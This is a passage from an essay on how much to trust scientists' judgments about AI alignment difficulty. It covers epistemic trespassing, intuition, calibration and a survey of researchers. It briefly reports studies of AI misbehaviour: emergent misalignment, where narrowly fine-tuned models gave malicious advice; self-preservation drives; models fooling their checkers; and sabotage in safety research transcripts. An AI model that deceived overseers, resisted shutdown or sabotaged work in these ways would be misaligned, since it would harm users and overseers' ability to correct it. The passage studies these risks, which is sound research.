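A scientist with no forecasting record on alignment might still deserve trust if the question falls within a field they have mastered. Under premise 3 of the argument for deference, alignment difficulty does, because it is the kind of technical question that able scientists answer well. Whether that is true depends largely on what the scientist knows.

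### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) treats a field as a set of questions, which can be very narrow. Experts in a field have enough evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgment in another, where they lack the evidence, the skill or both. Ballantyne's first example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer.

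Experts in this sense can still be wrong. Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken. So a scientist can be wrong about alignment even when it lies within their field, and someone judging it from outside their own field can be right by luck.

Trespassing is easiest to miss on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. A geologist who answers confidently from geological evidence alone may not realise they are trespassing, because the question is partly geological.

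The difficulty of alignment has always been both a philosophical and a technical question. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to philosophical arguments about superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Machine learning researchers then turned these worries into a technical agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered problems such as reward hacking and scalable oversight. LeCun is therefore answering a question that philosophers raised when he dismisses the danger, while Yudkowsky is making a claim about machine learning when he predicts that current methods will produce something uncontrollable, so each could object that the other is speaking outside his expertise.

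Ballantyne thinks people who notice that they are trespassing on another field usually have two reasonable options. They can learn that field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists began to claim that free will is an illusion. Or they can confidently answer only the part of the question that falls in their own field. They may also make conditional claims. A computer scientist who knows little about corporate rivalry can still say that if companies skip a certain test, a certain fault will get through. Carlsmith's chain of six conditional probabilities suits this approach because different experts could estimate different ones.

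Anyone who remains confident about the whole question needs a defence, and Ballantyne considers three. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology. A computer scientist who regards arguments about superintelligence as science fiction relies on this defence. Ballantyne replies that outsiders are bad at recognising a worthless field, and that anyone who studied a field closely enough to be sure it was worthless would no longer be trespassing.

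Scientists who judge a question outside their field can also say that evidence from their own field settles it, but then they have to explain why informed people still disagree. Hinton and LeCun have much the same knowledge of neural networks and draw opposite conclusions, so that knowledge probably doesn't settle the question. The remaining defence is that the scientists' skills carry over to the other field. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, argue that this becomes less likely the further people stray from their own field. Even if the skills carried over perfectly, the scientists would still lack the other field's evidence.

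### Who owns a question

Some of Ballantyne's critics object that he makes fields sound more separate than they are. Training in one field often provides part of the competence needed in the next. An estate agent who has watched hundreds of buyers apply for mortgages may well spot a mistake in the paperwork, and the lender should listen to her. *Advocacy* reports something similar from interviews with 47 climate scientists. Some thought their training let them discuss neighbouring fields far better than a layperson could, though they found it difficult to say where one area of expertise ended and another began.

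This correction is fair, and it strengthens the case for giving weight to Hinton's and LeCun's judgments more than to a physicist's. Machine learning overlaps heavily with alignment on whether RLHF will keep working as models improve, but hardly on whether governments will agree to slow development.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith raises the more basic question of who gets to decide who is a trespasser. Ballantyne's examples include the biologist Richard Dawkins, whom philosophers of religion accuse of misunderstanding their subject. But Dawkins has made religion his main work for at least a decade, and Smith doesn't see why the philosophers should own the subject. Communities of experts mostly certify their own members, and some, in Smith's phrase, are squatting on a subject they haven't mastered. His example is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics,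 whose members won Nobel Prizes with models that he thinks bore little resemblance to reality, and then gave bad advice in the financial crisis.

Alignment specialists' expertise is also open to doubt. Smith points out that chemists can prove their expertise by making things happen with chemicals. Nobody can yet prove expertise in alignment by producing an aligned superintelligence, so a sceptic may reasonably ask why the specialists get to call anyone else an outsider. They do have some results on current models, which are stronger evidence of expertise than astrologers can offer but weaker than what chemists can.

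Smith also thinks trespassers do a lot of good. He cites a study in which researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) likewise credits trespassers with some of the significant discoveries in the history of science. But in these cases somebody could test the newcomers' ideas and discard the bad ones, whereas a listener can't test a physicist's p(doom). The physicist might have excellent new ideas for alignment research and still estimate probabilities poorly.

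### Belief, assertion and knowing whom to trust

Ballantyne mainly objects to the trespasser's own unjustified confidence. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, is more concerned with the audience. He holds that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices, whether or not the trespasser realises it. If he is right, a physicist who privately believes alignment is easy does much less harm than one who uses a Nobel Prize to persuade the public.

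A scientist can reduce the harm by saying where their expertise stops. One of the climate scientists in *Advocacy* thought that people who speak outside their field without saying so lose credibility even on the subjects they know. Hinton's admission that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate helps in this way, but a headline that gives only his percentage leaves it out. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta 2022) argues for a stricter standard in court, where expert witnesses who stray from their field can't excuse themselves by adding that they aren't speaking as experts.

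The weight an expert's opinion deserves outside their field depends more on how reliable they are there than on whether they are to blame for trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but argue that this isn't enough. A justified trespasser also needs a sense of whom to defer to and when to be careful about dissenting, which people acquire mainly through long experience in a field. A physicist could read the main papers on deceptive AI in a month, but would need much longer to learn which experiments the specialists consider contrived or whose objections they take seriously. Without this knowledge, the physicist may give a weak result as much weight as a strong one.

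Levy also argues, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, that a novice who chooses between experts by Goldman's criteria is doing something close to trespassing. A novice might, for example, trust one expert less than another because of a financial interest, but can't do this reliably without knowing how much such interests distort judgment in that field. The point is sound, but it gives little guidance on alignment, where listeners have no consensus to fall back on. Those who have to act must still weigh the experts somehow, though Levy's argument is a reason to treat the resulting weights as tentative.

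### What each kind of scientist knows

At least four kinds of knowledge bear on how hard alignment will be:

- how training shapes behaviour, meaning what a network tends to learn when developers reward some answers and penalise others
- results on current models, including tests that companies haven't published
- arguments about more capable agents, such as the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off
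- institutions and incentives, which largely determine whether companies take the time to solve the problem

A machine learning pioneer such as Hinton or LeCun knows as much as anyone about how training works, but both men often rely on other kinds of argument. Hinton uses the analogy of a five-year-old supervising an adult. LeCun's comparison to jet engines draws on the history of engineering, and a historian of aviation could probably assess it better than he can. Hinton deserves more deference on his point about teaching a system to give answers people like than on his analogy, because that point is a claim about what training does to a network.

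Physicists are skilled with quantitative models and sometimes have experience with dangerous technology, but little in physics helps to predict what a neural network will learn. Hallberg was qualified to warn about algorithms in nuclear command and control mainly because she runs the Pugwash Conferences, rather than because of her research on condensed matter. The name of a prize can also mislead readers about the winner's expertise. Hinton, for example, won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

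A mathematician can tell whether a proof works, which is useful when people argue that alignment is impossible in principle. Some of them appeal to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that rules out any general procedure for deciding, for every possible computer program, whether it will behave in some specified way. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and engineers do produce them. Whether they could do so for an advanced AI system depends on how developers build it, which the mathematician may know nothing about.

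A philosopher is more likely to have worked on arguments about very capable agents, and to notice when an argument changes what it means by "hard". Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who says that engineers start from problems in existing systems, while philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to proceed without many details. Sometimes those details are decisive. For example, Carlsmith's estimate of how likely aligned systems are to be much harder to build depends heavily on what training does, and someone who trains models has more evidence about that.

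An alignment specialist usually knows something about how models are trained, what experiments have found, and the arguments about alignment, which is the best reason to prefer specialists on the technical question. Christiano, for example, has spent years studying how RLHF might fail. He has less of an advantage on questions about institutions. A security engineer may be a better judge of how long AI companies would need to fix their security. Specialists are also self-selected, since people who already find the problem alarming are more likely to make a career of it.

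Scientists can make up for some of these gaps without changing jobs. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves, though he couldn't have built a detector himself. In one test, he and a physicist in the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and most of the physicists who compared the answers couldn't tell which were his.

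A physicist who had talked with alignment specialists for years could tell the public which objections the specialists have already answered and whether the answers are any good. That would be useful even if the physicist had never run an experiment on a model. Bengio has contributed to alignment research himself by proposing systems that predict without pursuing goals, so he has relevant expertise on technical questions. LeCun's proposal for hard-wired guardrails is also about alignment, whatever the specialists think of it.

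### Experts on systems that do not exist

Someone might object that nobody is an expert on aligning systems far more capable than people, because no such systems exist to study. If expertise requires enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably, then the field has no experts, and a physicist who gives an opinion about it is going outside physics but not intruding on anyone else's expertise.

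Little is known about alignment, as the objection says. But Ballantyne allows that a field can have open questions, and expects its experts to be good at telling what is known from what isn't. An alignment specialist may not know whether any method will work on a superintelligent system, but can know that a particular method has already failed on a weaker one. An outsider who doesn't know about that failure may confidently propose the same method.

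The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic were similar, since nobody had studied the new virus but some people had studied other viruses. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that laypeople, including experts from other fields, were badly placed to settle disputes among the specialists. They usually had only a general grasp of the science, and people tend to think they understand mechanisms much better than they do. Smith offers a good counterexample, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who challenged official advice on masks and turned out to be right. But he admits that many other outsiders were cranks, and a listener in early 2020 would have had to tell her apart from them before anyone knew she was right.

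A new problem reduces specialists' advantage without giving outsiders any knowledge, so everyone should be less confident. How much of the advantage remains depends on the claim. Specialists have plenty of evidence about whether developers can make the next model behave as intended. For claims about superintelligent systems, they have to extrapolate, and nobody has tested how well they do it. A historian of arms races might be just as good as they are at judging whether companies will slow down for safety.

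### What machine learning researchers know about alignment

People with a background in machine learning might be expected to know something about alignment research. Field tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, of whom 111 (about 10%) responded. He found most of the people he invited through NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the project. Respondents needed only graduate coursework or a year of professional experience in machine learning, so probably few of them are eminent.

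Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
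| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

In his abstract, Field mistakenly says that only 21% of people had heard of instrumental convergence. According to his results section, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. If 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

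Knowing a concept's name is also an imperfect test of understanding it. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Most people who train neural networks do something close to this, yet 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although most respondents didn't know the standard name for the argument.

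That was one of nine statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based them on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's mean.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
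|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
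| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation drives to emerge and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The groups differed much more about whether people can always turn AI off than about whether such drives will emerge, so their disagreement may be mainly about control.

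The least concerned respondents knew the least about alignment concepts. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

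Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The causation could also go the other way, because people who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, which were three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the passages. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments, though people can't learn much about alignment in a few minutes.

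The comparison between groups is weaker still, because it includes very few safety researchers. Field's occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The safety researchers' means are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's mean would have risen by 0.57. Most of them came from the same fellowship. The correlations cover the whole sample, so a few worried people who knew the literature well could also account for much of the link between knowledge and concern.

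The survey had a 10% response rate, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, it probably overstates how much machine learning researchers in general know about alignment. The most concerned respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts.

A machine learning scientist who calls alignment easy may not have read the arguments that it is hard. An interviewer could check by asking the scientist to explain instrumental convergence and say where the argument goes wrong.

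## Whether intuition carries over to a new problem

A scientist who has never heard of instrumental convergence may still have a strong sense of how hard alignment will be. Hinton and LeCun have trained neural networks for decades, and people with that much experience often know things they can't put into words. Someone who defers to them relies partly on that knowledge, which they gained from systems much weaker than the ones they are now judging.

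### What makes an intuition trustworthy

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, including professional statisticians, while Gary Klein had long studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together in 2009, but they mostly agreed. The paper adopts Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, meaning that a cue in the situation brings back a memory that gives the expert the answer. By one estimate, chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, so a good move occurs to them before they have calculated anything. Klein's commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem.

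An expert's intuitions are reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders get plenty of practice but fail the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Feeling sure does not make an expert's intuition reliable when either condition is missing. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment develops only under conditions like these.

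The nurses' skill was also narrow. Some of the signs of infection they looked for in babies were the opposite of those in adults, so an excellent nurse from an adult ward could have misread the babies without realizing it.

According to the education blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, as a meteorologist's does, and "wicked" if the feedback is absent or biased. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of a wicked environment, in which an early twentieth-century physician often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Each patient he infected seemed to be further evidence of his skill.

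One person can have good intuitions about some parts of a job and bad ones about others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. For example, a financial analyst may be good at telling whether a company will prosper but bad at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among mathematicians and among physicists doing physics, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

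### The next training run, today's models and later systems

A developer predicting the next training run works in a fairly kind learning environment. Developers do many runs, get results within hours or weeks, and can compare each result with what they expected. Some results are also very regular. For example, a language model's error in predicting text tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power. A researcher who has watched hundreds of runs may well sense early that one is going wrong.

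Feedback on how current models behave is more mixed. Anyone can ask a model a thousand questions and read the answers, but some faults don't show up that way. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the alignment non-profit TruthfulAI, describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what a model without safeguards could do. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which the staff using them hadn't noticed. Anyone who formed an intuition by working with those models would have learned from incomplete feedback.

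Nobody has had any practice with systems more capable than people. Such systems may well follow regular patterns, but we don't know which of today's cues will still be valid for them. If the pessimists are right, the environment will also be wicked, because a system able to fool its checkers would pass every test, and the developer, like the physician, would become more confident each time.

Optimists can reply that capability grows in steps, so developers can practice on each generation of models before the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to show up on small tasks first, and if they do, developers may never need intuitions about more than the next generation. But someone who predicts today how alignment will turn out is making a prediction about every generation. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time about whether one generation's methods will work on the next. If the errors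 are independent, the expert's chance of being right about five generations in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, not to arguments. A proof can be valid even if the mathematician has never had feedback on a similar one. Hinton argues that rewarding an AI for answers people like may not give it the goals they had in mind. Listeners who can follow this argument don't need to trust Hinton's instincts, but those who can't have to accept or reject his judgment as a whole. Scientists rarely say how much of their p(doom) comes from argument and how much from intuition.

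### Chemists on Soviet farming

A scientist might lack trained intuitions about alignment and still be better than most people at reasoning about it. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes a 1983 study by Voss, Tyler and Yengo that tested whether scientific reasoning carries over to a distant subject. Voss and his colleagues asked four groups of people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and to say how they would increase production. The groups were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other areas such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

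The chemists did no differently from the undergraduates. Both groups spent little time working out what the problem was and then proposed many concrete fixes, with short arguments for each. The political scientists analysed the problem at length and proposed a few abstract solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of reasoning.

The researchers measured how people reasoned, since nobody could try the plans on Soviet farms. The undergraduates were studying Soviet policy at the time, so the chemists may have used general ability to make up for knowledge they lacked. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the right skills but not enough knowledge to apply them. That explanation reflects better on the chemists, but it would not have made their advice more useful to a minister.

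Skills carry over better between neighbouring fields. Schunn and Anderson describe a 1993 study by Schraagen, who asked psychologists to design an experiment to find out what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists in sensory psychology, and more systematically than students. But other specialists rated the outsiders' designs much worse. The designs were logical, but practical problems made them unlikely to work.

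In Schunn and Anderson's study, participants used a computer program to design experiments on why people remember things better when they encounter them at longer intervals. Memory researchers and other psychologists shared many general research skills that bright undergraduates lacked, though there were only four memory researchers and six other psychologists.

A machine learning researcher who is new to alignment could probably design a sound experiment but might not know which approaches tend to fail in practice.

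### Why outsiders can still solve problems

Outsiders do better when somebody can check their answers. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash prizes for solutions to research problems, most of which their own scientists had failed to solve. Companies posted 166 problems, 993 people submitted solutions, and 59 of them won prizes for solving 49 of the problems.

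Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the solvers to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem was from their own expertise. Among the 320 who gave complete answers, 39 of them winners, each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This effect is small and only weakly significant. It lost statistical significance when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams, which they put down to the smaller sample. Even so, it is surprising that specialists didn't do clearly better. One reason may be that the companies' specialists had already tried the usual methods, leaving problems that needed a different approach.

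The companies could also tolerate many bad ideas, because they had published their criteria in advance and paid only for solutions that met them. They received roughly 1,640 submissions, about ten per problem, and 75 won. That was a good result for the companies, which had failed to solve the problems themselves. But someone who had to trust one submission picked at random would have ended up with a losing one more than 95% of the time.

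It is also harder to show that a problem is hard than to show that it can be solved. One working solution, no matter who finds it, is enough to show that a problem can be solved. If everyone has failed so far, the problem may be very hard, or perhaps nobody has tried the right approach.

Jeppesen and Lakhani give the example of the prize of up to £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea to within a stated margin of error. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, held that only an astronomical method could work. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a very accurate clock. People could test the clock by taking it to sea, but they had no such test for Newton's opinion until Harrison had succeeded.

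If a physicist proposes a new way to detect deception in today's models, researchers can try it right away, much as Harrison's clocks could be tested at sea. They can't quickly test a physicist's claim that alignment is impossible or that it will be easy, which is more like Newton's doubt that a clock could solve the longitude problem.

### Nobel disease and the successful crossings

People who distrust eminent scientists outside their own fields often bring up "Nobel disease", a joking name for the tendency of some laureates to adopt strange beliefs. Linus Pauling, the usual example, promoted high doses of vitamin C for cancer, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic found that high oral doses did not help patients. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for inventing a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS.

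People who think outsiders have a lot to offer can cite Max Delbrück and Luis Alvarez. Delbrück trained as a physicist, moved into biology in the 1930s and shared the 1969 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for his work on viruses that infect bacteria. Alvarez, who won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics, worked with his geologist son, Walter, and two nuclear chemists. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. They had found unusually high levels of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids, in clay from that time. Most geologists now agree that an asteroid struck then, and the impact is the leading explanation for the extinction.

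We can't work out from these lists how often laureates go wrong outside their fields, because we don't know how many ventured an opinion, including the ordinary opinions nobody remembers. For example, lists of ten notorious failures and ten famous successes would look the same whether 40 laureates had ventured outside their fields or 400, but the rate of notorious failure would be 25% in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

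To show that winning a prize makes scientists less reliable, someone would also have to compare laureates with equally able scientists who never won. This is difficult because newspapers rarely report the odd beliefs of scientists without a Nobel Prize. Delbrück doesn't belong in the comparison, since he changed fields more than thirty years before he won his prize.

The cases show what succeeding in a new field can involve. Delbrück spent decades in his. Alvarez worked with a geologist, and other researchers could test their idea by looking for iridium in clay of the same age elsewhere. Pauling's claim was also testable, and tests showed that he was wrong.

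### Predicting experiments in one's own field

The specialists may not have good intuitions either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI researchers could tell which of two research ideas would work better. They took pairs of competing ideas from published conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to break its own rules, and removed the results. They counted an idea as the better one if it had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

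They then recruited 25 experts on language models, five for each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. Each expert spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote of the five. The vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the rate expected from chance.

With only 45 pairs, bad luck could account for part of this. A panel whose true accuracy was 60% would do this badly about 9% of the time. The pairs were also harder than average, and researchers choosing their next project would think for longer than nine minutes. But two other figures are weaker evidence of the experts' skill than they seem. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues counted only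 the best expert on each topic, but they chose that expert after seeing the scores. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would average about 69%.

The results were partly predictable, however. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, GPT-4.1, by giving it extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs. With a tool for finding related papers, it was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a full set of 1,585, while models without the extra training did no better than chance. So the descriptions contained some valid cues, which the experts either hadn't learned or didn't use consistently. Kahneman and Klein would expect this, because algorithms tend to beat people where cues are weak. The experts also had far less feedback than the model, since no researcher runs 6,000 experiments in a career. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning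 experiments?* (2026), the best predictions about research ideas have come from models fine-tuned on past outcomes.

People did better in some of the 2026 studies. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read packets of evidence about 100 AI-related advances and predicted what would happen. They were right on 73% of yes-or-no questions, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The advances had already happened, so some participants may have half-remembered the answers, although the researchers told them to skip any advances they recognised. It may also be easier to predict whether a field will achieve something than which of two methods will perform better.

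People did worse in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), where researchers, including those running the six experiments, predicted the results poorly.

Tests like these probably understate how much researchers know. *TasteVal* (2026) points out that someone who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it. Researchers therefore tend to run the experiments they are unsure about, and the data leave out their many correct predictions about obvious cases. But the difficulty of alignment is not obvious, so their record on uncertain experiments is more relevant.

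### A surprise about misbehaviour

The most relevant failure of prediction is about how training changes a model's character. In 2025 Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which it gave users code with security holes and didn't warn them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Most researchers would have expected it to write bad code but otherwise stay the same. Evans's team called the result emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow task. Producing it took only 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

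The effect disappeared when Evans's team used secure code instead. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code in that version was just as insecure, but the examples no longer involved deceiving the user.

Before publishing, the team asked people to predict the result without telling them what it was. Evans told 80,000 Hours that people in this "little survey" did not expect it, and that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who did follow-up work, say the survey showed experts found the result highly unexpected. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* adds that the survey was pre-registered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plan in advance.

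A survey of this kind is better evidence than asking people afterwards, because the result now seems easy to explain. Evans suggests that an assistant that is malicious about code and kind about everything else would be a very odd character, one that hardly appears in the text models learn from, so training more easily produces a generally bad one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one, which supports part of this explanation. Many people who hear the explanation will feel that they could have predicted the result.

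But we can't infer from the survey how often experts are wrong about such things, because researchers are more likely to run a survey when they already have a surprising result. The list of misguided laureates has the same weakness. The survey does show that specialists could miss something important about how a current model generalises from its training, even though they could have run the experiment themselves at any time.

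Later work has confirmed that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but the details are still unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that results depend on the choice of judge and scoring thresholds, and that two models that misbehave at nearly the same overall rate can do so in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once when researchers trained them on a few good examples. The recovery depended largely on differences in response length in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Someone who saw only the first result would have formed the wrong intuition about how easily such a model recovers.

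## Fame, confidence and accuracy

The specialists who failed to foresee emergent misalignment could still have been useful advisers if they had known how unsure to be. Premise 4 of the argument for deference is that scientists' public statements reflect how confident they really are. But a sincere scientist can still be far too confident, and a listener who takes the stated confidence at face value assumes that it matches how often the scientist is right.

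### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If Hinton gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and none comes, his estimate may still have been exactly right. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* makes the same point about bird flu. An expert who gave a 70% chance of a pandemic should have been surprised when none came, but that didn't make the forecast indefensible.

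Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, measures both. For yes-or-no questions, it is usually

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

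where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version counts both possible answers, which doubles every score.)

Suppose Ada and Ben each answer ten questions, and six of the events happen. Ada says 95% every time and Ben says 60%.

Ada: (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.3625

Ben: (6 × 0.40² + 4 × 0.60²) ÷ 10 = 0.24

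Ada would have done better by saying 50% on every question. Ben is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which six events will happen. Cara has some idea. She says 80% on five questions, and four of those events happen. She says 40% on the other five, and two happen. Her score is 0.20.

Each score has three parts. The base depends only on the proportion of events that happened (0.6 × 0.4), so forecasters can't change it. Miscalibration raises the score, and discrimination lowers it.

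| Forecaster | Base | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.24 | +0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cara | 0.24 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

Ten questions are enough to show that Ada is overconfident, because someone whose 95% was accurate would do this badly only about once in a thousand tries. They are too few to distinguish Ben from a forecaster who says 75%, because even a perfectly calibrated one would do this badly 22% of the time. No scientist has yet had a prediction about aligning systems more capable than people confirmed or refuted. Forecasting tournaments have begun to score predictions about AI progress, but most of the evidence on experts' confidence comes from other subjects.

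### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years asking experts to predict political and economic events and checking what happened, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, counts 82,361 predictions by 284 people. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, says they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. An expert might be asked whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more, and would divide ten points among the three outcomes. If Begley's total counts each outcome separately, the experts answered about 27,000 questions.

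The political experts Philip Tetlock studied were overconfident. In an interview with Van Nuys (2005), *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, he said that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, and events they called 70% likely happened about half the time.

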